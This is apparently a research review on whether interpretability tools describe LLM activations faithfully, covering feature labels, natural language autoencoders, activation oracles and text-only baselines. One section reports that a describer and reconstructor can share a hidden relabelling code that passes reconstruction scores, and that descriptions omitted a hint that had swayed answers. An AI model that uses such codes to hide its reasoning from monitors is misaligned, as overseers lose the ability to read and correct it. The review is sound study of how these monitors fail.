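In the mixed case, the theme's term is positive and the details' term is zero. The explainer has inferred something about the theme, then added details that usually go with it.

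The best evidence comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe whole activations rather than single features. An NLA is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They had another model extract the NLA's claims about the text Opus was reading and check each claim against that text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which quotes the results, 64% of claims about themes passed this check, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details.

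The false claims were usually on topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention.

Higher accuracy on themes doesn't show much by itself, because themes are easier to guess. But the describing model receives only the activation, not the text, so if it regularly gets the theme right, it must be reading the theme from the activation. The details are harder to interpret. The activation may have lost them, and the describing model may have filled the gap with something typical. A faithful lossy description would have stopped at the theme. Or Opus may actually have represented the royal annals while reading about Korean records, in which case the claim was wrong about the text but described the activation correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore limit their accuracy findings to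 claims about the text. They advise readers to trust themes more than specifics, and to give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens.

Labels for single features can have the same structure. The *SAEExplainer* label for the "Hates" feature correctly identifies film titles with that word, then adds that this indicates "provocative or humorous themes". The training reward depends on the highest activation that any of the generated texts produces, so including a guess doesn't lower the reward as long as one text still triggers the feature just as strongly.

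### Concepts without words

Bills and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that some neurons might represent single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. An explainer limited to existing words then has to choose the closest one, which can make the label false rather than just incomplete.

Suppose a feature fires on 70 positive reviews and 30 other texts in a test set, but not on another 60 positive reviews. "Positive sentiment" is the nearest common term, but positive sentiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for the feature to fire. The explainer may have identified exactly what activates the feature and lost accuracy only when it had to choose a term.

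Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such concepts. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit OpenAI found in 2017 whose value tracked the sentiment of text fairly well. They think "sentiment" is a reasonable label, but would prefer a new word for the machine's version, to remind researchers that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody yet understands. They argue that new words would also make researchers less likely to see human-like ideas in networks, and that people could use these words alongside ordinary language.

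They accept that a new word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't explain it. People would still have to learn what it means. They cite earlier work in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts extracted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, as evidence that unfamiliar machine concepts can sometimes be taught.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested part of the idea with Gemma. They kept the model fixed and trained only the numerical representation of each new word, using example answers that were, for instance, short, flattering or wrong. They then asked Gemma to describe each word and replaced the word in the prompt with that description. Over seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the example answers. Gemma's longer descriptions closed 83%, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%. For answers that overuse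 the word "like", the new word closed the whole gap, while the description closed only 32%.

So a paragraph of existing words often did nearly as well as a new word, but single existing words did much worse. But all seven concepts already had simple English descriptions, so the experiments don't show how well a model could describe a concept people have no words for. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both neologism papers, says it is not yet clear when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

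Some people object to the proposal because they expect the concepts of machines and humans to converge as models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that systems with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack. Another objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can cover any concept. They concede that this may be so but find long descriptions cumbersome. A feature label such as "Positive sentiment in some reviews, plus some texts of other kinds" is clumsy but true, so a false label may be due to the word limit as much as to a gap in the language. A new word with no explanation avoids the false claim only because it makes no claim, so it is no more informative than the feature's index number.

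### When the expected label is good enough

There is a reasonable case for labels that match expectations. People use labels to find their way around millions of features, and a familiar term helps them more than an exact description they can't follow. Accurate expectations also improve an explainer's guesses. If nine in ten features with pep talks among their top excerpts detect encouragement, an explainer that ignores this pattern will make more mistakes.

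Some assumptions are unavoidable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how far an explanation of a single decision, such as a refused loan, narrows down the functions that a user thinks the system might be computing. If the user makes weak assumptions or none, common kinds of explanation give no useful information about the function. They become informative once the user can assume that the function is simple or robust. By analogy, five excerpts and a short label give very little information about a feature to a reader who thinks it might do anything on other text.

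Labels written from excerpts also do fairly well in tests. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues found that labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 86% for capturing the inputs that activate a feature, compared with 84% for the explainer the researchers trained. Neuronpedia's method also shows the explainer how strongly the feature fires, so these scores don't measure guessing alone.

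The strength of this defence depends on what the labels are for. If 95 features in 100 do what their top excerpts suggest, an explainer that always writes the expected label is right about those 95, which is good enough for browsing. But the other five do something unexpected, and those are the features a researcher is looking for when checking a model for hidden behaviour.

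## Comparing a label with one written without access to the network's internals

To check whether a label depends only on visible clues, researchers can give the same task to two models, one that reads the network's activations and a no-access baseline that sees only the text, and compare their scores. If the baseline does as well as the other model, the test gives no evidence that the other model's description came from the network's activations.

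The obvious baseline for a feature label is an explainer that sees the feature's top excerpts without the activation values. This explainer still has a little access to the network's internals, because the activations determined which excerpts it sees. Showing it random text instead would remove that access, but would also leave it with no evidence about the feature. The comparison is simpler for descriptions of whole activations, where the baseline sees the text that the network was reading. The most detailed experiments concern these descriptions.

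### Subjects and observers

The design comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked whether people who explain their own behaviour observe its causes or guess them. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

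Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses to find out where such wrong answers come from. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five factors: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Other participants, the observers, never saw the file and answered only general questions, such as how someone's good looks would affect how much they liked her.

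| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had applied the same everyday theories about what influences such judgments. They proposed crediting people with awareness of a cause only when their reports are more accurate than an observer's. By that standard, the readers' accurate reports about intelligence are not evidence of awareness, because the observers' guesses correlated with the true effects at 0.98. The other three ratings are more informative, because the readers' reports resembled the observers' guesses far more than the true effects, even though the readers had made the judgments themselves.

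Each of these correlations rests on only five factors, several of which the researchers chose because earlier work had shown that their effects were implausible. The article became famous, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe its legacy as mixed because no experimental research programme had continued its work.

### Answering questions about an activation without seeing it

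*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar standard to language models that describe the activations of other models. The paper uses "privileged information" to mean what someone can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

The two methods tested, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), work on whole activations, not on single features. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a describing model while it processes a question, and needs no extra training. LIT fine-tunes the describing model to answer questions from the activations of every token. In the main task, the target model reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the describing model must name the country's currency. Other questions cover where a food comes from, which sport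 or position an athlete plays, which company makes a product and which constellation a star belongs to. The baseline is a copy of the same model that receives the original text and the question but no activations.

| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Although LIT and the baseline tied overall on Llama, LIT did significantly better on athletes' sports (0.84 to 0.76) and positions (0.66 to 0.59), and significantly worse on the origins of foods (0.45 to 0.58). Patchscopes did badly even under a scoring rule that favoured it by counting an answer as correct if it appeared in the output from any layer.

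LIT never saw the text, so it must have got something from the activations. It might have recovered only the text itself, which researchers call text inversion, and then answered from its own general knowledge. Li and colleagues tested whether this was possible by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from the activations of one layer. They then gave an ordinary copy of Llama only the rebuilt text. When the rebuilding model had the activations of every token, Llama's answers were again right 64% of the time on average. With a single activation, the rebuilt text was much less accurate, and the best version averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. So the activations contained enough of the text for a model to match LIT by inversion alone, although the experiment doesn't show that LIT worked this way.

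A fairer test needs questions that a model can't answer from the text. Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies for them and fine-tuned the target model on the biographies. The describing model had no other information about these people, so it could answer questions about them only by reading the target's activations or by guessing. In the first version, each person's attributes matched what the name would suggest. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up the attributes as well.

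When asked which country a person came from, LIT scored 0.72 in the first version, 0.03 after the shuffle and zero in the third. The text-only baseline scored 0.36, 0.02 and zero. Li and colleagues think LIT did better in the first version partly because it had learned to answer briefly, while the baseline often ran out of room before reaching an answer. When they scored the describing model's answers about the shuffled people against the original, unshuffled facts, more of the answers were right. This is a clear case of an expectation-matching description, because the describing model tended to report what a person's name suggested instead of what the target had learned, even though it had access to the target's activations.

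A model can store a fact in its weights without representing it at the layer given to the describing model. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the activations averaged only 0.25, so the activations may have contained few of the facts stored in the target model.

The last test avoids this difficulty by reversing the roles. Li and colleagues trained the describing model on facts about the invented people and gave it activations from a target that had not been trained on them, so a faithful description would score zero. LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, compared with 0.24 and 0.35 when the target had been trained on the facts. Training the target on the facts seems to have made no difference to the score, though the two tests may not have used the same people, and some answers could be lucky guesses from a short list.

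These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers need tests that control for where the knowledge comes from, not that describing activations is useless.

### Activation oracles and text inversion

The same problem affects activation oracles, models trained to answer any question about another model's activations. An oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, and it receives that model's activations at reserved places in its prompt, one for each token, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes. It may invent a fluent but wrong answer, or reach a right one through text inversion.

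Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to write training questions that can't be answered by inversion. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. Replacing the older question set with this one raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. On a task about why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given the activations of the last 50 tokens, which was better than the target model scored on the same question with the full text. With only the last token's activation, the oracle scored 1.26. A researcher who gives an oracle too few activations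 could therefore miss a real advantage.

Another way to rule out text inversion is to hold the text fixed and change the network. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used networks fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever outputting it. They described the activations with NLAs trained on the networks before fine-tuning. Networks built on the same base model received the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word. A network's own word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of token positions in the prompt, and another network's word at no more than 2.8%. A model given only the text would have to produce the same descriptions for all three networks, so the descriptions must have drawn on the activations.

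The comparison with the wrong networks is essential because some words turn up whichever network is being described. In a similar test, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that "book" appeared in 40% of descriptions of one model's variants that had nothing to do with books. Without that check, the method would have seemed much better at finding "book" than it was.

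### Predicting behaviour from the transcript alone

A secret word planted by fine-tuning stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the text, whereas the causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the text. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's internals help with these ordinary cases, and included labels for single features in the comparison.

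They first collected odd behaviour by models in real conversations. For example, when given a function called randomNum(max, min), Google's Gemma 3 27B usually stated the function's range incorrectly. The researchers then edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour recurred. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

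Each edit was paired with the claim that it would substantially change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. A predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, read NLA descriptions or look up the labels of the 15 most active SAE features at chosen tokens. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

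| What the predictor had | AUROC | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 73% | 74% |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 69% | 76% |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 63% | 81% |
| Transcript and SAE labels | 0.812 | 66% | 77% |

The accuracies for the oracle and the SAE labels are inferred from how often each tool changed the predictor's answer and in which direction, so they could be off by a percentage point. Overall accuracy was between 71% and 74% in every case. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not improve with the tools either, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with some of them. Its score fell from 0.793 to 0.746 with SAE labels and to 0.654 with the NLA.

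The predictor used what the tools gave it, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In one case, Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, which an observer might expect because xQc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the NLA's descriptions helped by revealing that Gemma had a memorized association with a piece of code.

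Of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, only 3 had an NLA description that stated the connection between cause and effect. Hints of the connection were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the transcript.

This result is weaker evidence about labels than it may seem, because an SAE label describes what a feature responds to, and even a perfectly faithful one might not help anybody predict the effect of renaming a parameter. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that the activations may not contain the causal relationship, or that current tools may fail to extract it. Still, their result means that someone who finds such labels illuminating about a particular behaviour may have learned nothing that the transcript didn't already show.

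They ran a similar check on four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to explain strange behaviour, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian. Two older Claude models received only a description of the behaviour and listed their five best guesses at the cause. For every case, both models named the NLA's explanation among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The explanations may well be right, but a model could also have reached them by guessing from the description alone. A list of guesses doesn't show which one is correct, and Karvonen and colleagues consider identifying the correct explanation the more important skill.

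### Why models explain themselves better

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model explains its own features better than most other models do. They trained several explainers on Neuronpedia labels to label SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer received a feature's direction and layer number but no excerpts. The scores below are correlations between real and simulated activations, multiplied by 100.

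| Explainer | Held-out SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a pre-trained mapping | 45.2 | 33.8 |

Expectations based on visible text can't explain these differences, because the explainers saw no text. They could have learned which labels are common, but that wouldn't explain the differences either, since they all trained on labels from the same source. A better explanation is that a model can read its own directions more easily than another model's. The 70B model needs a mapping from the target's activations to its own, and when the researchers trained that mapping in advance, the 70B model did as well as the target on SAE features. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage follows from the architecture, because a model works in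 its own representational space, and so isn't evidence of introspection. This matters little for feature labels, because a label that an explainer has read from a direction depends on the feature whether or not the reading counts as introspection.

In a second task, expectation seems to account for much of a model's advantage in explaining itself. Li, Guo and colleagues ran a model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". Explainers had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. Qwen predicted its own output exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama predicting Qwen's. When the researchers withheld the inserted activations, Qwen got 59.9% right. With Llama as the target, the corresponding figures were 48.6% for Llama, 41.7% for Qwen and 45.2% for Llama without the inserted activations.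 In both cases, about half the advantage or more remained when the explainer couldn't see those activations.

This is probably because a copy of a model has the same knowledge and habits as the original, so its guess about what comes next is also a good guess about what the original will do. These guesses reflect the model's expectations rather than a human's, but they still don't come from reading the activation. The no-access baseline should be a copy of the target wherever possible, as it was in the experiments on currencies and athletes. If the baseline is a different model, an advantage that comes from sharing the target's knowledge would look like one that comes from access to its internals.

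Studies disagree on whether models can predict or explain their own behaviour, as opposed to their features. The privileged access hypothesis holds that a model can reach information about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports this hypothesis. It found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's descriptions of itself kept up with changes in its behaviour even though the answers it was trained on stayed the same. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found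 no consistent advantage for self-explanation, and the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predict that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed.

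### When a tie is informative

A tie with the baseline proves nothing about cases in which expectation and function coincide, because a faithful explainer and a guesser would give the same answer. If most of a test consists of such cases, even a perfect explainer can't be far ahead. Suppose that a share $d$ of features do something unexpected, and that the baseline is right about all the others and wrong about these. An explainer that labels a share $q$ of the unexpected features correctly, but gets a share $e$ of the ordinary ones wrong, leads the baseline by

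$$dq - (1-d)e$$

If 5% of the features in a test are unexpected, a perfect explainer beats the baseline by 5 percentage points. An explainer that labels half of the unexpected features correctly and makes no other mistakes leads by 2.5 points, which is five features in a test of 200. If it also mislabels 3% of the ordinary features, it falls slightly behind the baseline, even though it got information from the network that the baseline could not. On a test of only unexpected features, the same explainer would score 50% and the baseline would score zero.

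Only cases in which expectation and function diverge can therefore distinguish the two kinds of label, and features with surprising functions supply such cases.

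## Rebuilding the activation from its description

Another way to check a description is to have a second model rebuild the original activation from it. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain information about the original. This looks like a direct test of faithful compression, where the description is the code, the second model is the reader, and the gap between the two activations is the distortion. It also doesn't require human labels or a set of features with surprising functions.

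Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turn this check into a training method. They describe whole activations, not single features, so their results apply to feature labels only by analogy. The closest equivalent for a single feature is the simulation score. Its scorer is an ordinary language model that reads the label as English, whereas an NLA trains the model that writes the description together with the model that rebuilds the activation from it.

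### The two models and their training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one word. It never sees the text that produced the activation. It writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat{h}(z)$ of the same size as the original activation $h$. Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the two:

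$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned this average for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation. The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they turned into garbled strings while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) kept rising.

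Two measures keep the descriptions in English. Before the main training, both models learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. Claude was instructed to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point, so the verbalizer starts out imitating another model's guesses. This warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence discourages the verbalizer from drifting from how it wrote after the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

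### What changes as reconstruction improves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the Claude NLAs on five tasks where they could predict some of what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training on all five, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results therefore show that some of an activation's content reaches the description, but not that a reader learns anything they couldn't learn from the text.

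As with the Korean royal annals, claims about themes held up much better than claims about names and details. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although these results suggest that training should gradually remove them. The differences in damage were also too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

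Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness and truth separately in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They trained NLAs on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model judge answered questions using only the description. In separate runs, it compared each claim with the source text and counted faults in the writing.

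To find out whether descriptions contained more than the topic, they used pairs of similar texts that call for different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answered a question about one text, once with that text's description ($z$) and once with the description of its twin ($z'$). The score compares the probabilities it gave to the right answer $y$:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y \mid z')}$$

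A description that mentions only that somebody lent a book scores zero. Within a few hundred training updates, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. Each point multiplies the ratio of probabilities by about 2.7, so by then the descriptions contained considerably more about the particular text.

The descriptions also became less reliable. Lek and colleagues built an index that combines the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support with the number of writing faults. During training, this index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, and the index doesn't measure false claims alone. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more confabulation.

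They found the same combination in NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted, yet the judge could use the same descriptions to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A Qwen NLA correctly described the passage as giving someone's real name, but the names in its description were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. "Ellzell" ends in the same four letters as "Grizzell", so part of the spelling may have survived.

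These percentages come from checking claims against the text, so some of the unsupported claims could still be true of the activation, as with the royal annals, but that is hard to argue for three different names for one man.

### Which words the reconstruction depends on

A good reconstruction doesn't require much description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that could read the activations at 12 consecutive positions. A verbalizer could therefore get much of its score by recovering the last few words of the text. The 12-position NLA repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Descriptions can't copy long texts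 in full, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit them to under 500 tokens.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims by replacing each with a false one. For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference when changed (1.6% with the strictest threshold, 4.2% with the loosest). Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist of the description. The 2% is a lower bound, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the details may also be missing from the activation, since a simple classifier trained on activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as it recovered the gist.

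A forum post from July 2026, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, seems to contradict this. It examines an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B whose descriptions contained names, numbers and quotations, about 90% of them false. Replacing all of these with others of the same kind lowered FVE by an average of 0.219, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. In one case, changing "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" and Redmond to Austin ruined the reconstruction.

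Both results can be true. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, so the rest of the description still conveyed the gist, while the forum post's test replaced every specific at once. Names also convey themes. "Bing Maps" indicates mapping software and Microsoft even if the text mentions neither.

A false name can therefore earn more reward than a true but general description. Suppose an activation has two components, 0.8 for Korean history and 0.6 for official records. (The numbers are invented.)

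| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Korean history" | (1, 0) | 0.40 |
| "the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 |
| "Korean history, from official records" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

The passage never mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but naming it brings the reconstructor much closer to the original activation than "Korean history" does. The third description is true and more accurate, but if the verbalizer rarely writes it, training will favour naming the annals. That name is true if read as "something like these annals" but misleading if read literally.

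### Why relabelling leaves the score unchanged

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. Suppose an NLA correctly describes two activations, one from a poem that will end with "rabbit" and one from a poem that will end with "mouse". If the verbalizer swapped the two words whenever it wrote them, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activation, the score would stay the same even though each description would now name the wrong word.

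| Planned ending | Description after the swap | What the reconstructor works from |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | "the poem will end with *mouse*" | "the poem will end with *rabbit*" |
| mouse | "the poem will end with *rabbit*" | "the poem will end with *mouse*" |

Both descriptions are now false, but the rebuilt activations are exactly what they were before. In general, let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any relabelling that never gives two texts the same new wording and can be undone. Then

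$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The relabelling cancels out in the round trip from activation to activation, so FVE, or any other score that depends only on that round trip, is the same for the honest NLA and the scrambled one. But the two are very different for someone reading the descriptions. Denamganaï shows that a reader who takes a relabelled description at face value gets the same results as one who reads the original but assigns the wrong meanings to its words.

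The proof shows that the score permits a wholesale swap, but training makes one unlikely because it starts from English summaries and penalizes drift. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and readability might still go together in the NLAs that people train. Paraphrasing offers a partial check because the paraphraser reads the words as English. A paraphraser might turn the swapped "mouse" into "small rodent", which the reconstructor would not convert back into a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so their NLAs probably don't rely heavily on a private code.

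But such codes can develop. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose true content was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Even without a code, an NLA can reach a high FVE with very poor descriptions. In experiments that Denamganaï cites, an NLA that started from implausible descriptions ended with nearly the same FVE as a standard one.

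The proof doesn't apply directly to simulation scores for feature labels. An off-the-shelf scorer that takes "mouse" to mean a mouse would make worse predictions after the swap, so the score would fall.

### Recognizing a conversation without knowing what happened in it

Denamganaï then tested how much a reader could learn from the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote short, true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. It also wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model, acting as the reader, received the NLA's description and had to pick the true account. In an easier version of the test, the alternatives were accounts of other conversations.

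The score is the share of false accounts that the reader ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. Because the wording of the rivals might give the answer away, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description of the wrong conversation. If $A$ is the normal score and $A_0$ the score with the wrong description, the gain is

$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

A gain of 100% means that the evidence took the reader all the way from $A_0$ to a perfect score. The results for Qwen were:

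| Evidence | Score against other conversations | Score against close rivals | Gain against close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| NLA description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 12.0% |
| Activation, through a linear probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 17.3% |

The descriptions were good enough to recognize a conversation but helped little in deciding what had happened in it. Gemma's descriptions gave a larger gain, 26%, but it was still far below the gain from the transcript. Gemma's reconstructor recovered as much from Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did, so a private code doesn't explain the failure.

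This test alone can't distinguish a lossy but faithful description from one that simulates human expectations. A short, true description such as "a question about intellectual property" would also give the reader no way to choose between trademark and copyright. The linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activation, did little better than the descriptions, so a single activation near the end of a conversation may retain few such details. The transcript's near-perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, since Denamganaï kept only rivals that a judge reading the transcript had rejected.

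In another experiment, the verbalizer omitted information that was in the activation. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one answer, such as a professor's opinion, then ran each question again without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. The transcript alone doesn't show whether it had, but a linear probe could detect this from the activation. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and no reader gained more than 8% from Qwen's descriptions.

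### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld make a philosophical version of the argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description claiming that words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" activate a state, and that this state is where the model chooses to put bad news gently. The first claim identifies the state, while the second characterizes it by describing what it does.

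A reconstructor may need only the description's words to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the claim about bad news changes nothing. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as much as the new wording moves the rebuilt vector. Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to recover a state, not whether the description is true.

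They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to represent Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the internal signal for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the swap would probably not have had that effect.

The deletion results don't answer the objection, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing. Šekrst and Geld also argue that a claim's closeness to the text explains the results as well as its truth does. True claims about a text are usually closest to it, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones, and deleting them hurt reconstruction in the same order.

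The same gap affects feature labels. A scorer given both claims could predict the feature's values from the list of words alone, so a high simulation score would not support the claim about softening bad news. Šekrst and Geld want descriptions to put the two kinds of claim in separate fields, so that readers know which one the score supports. They worry that the public will miss the difference, since Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

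### Steering with edited descriptions

Supporters of NLAs can reply that the words do have the effects one would expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the results, $\Delta$, gave them a direction to add to the original activation:

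$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

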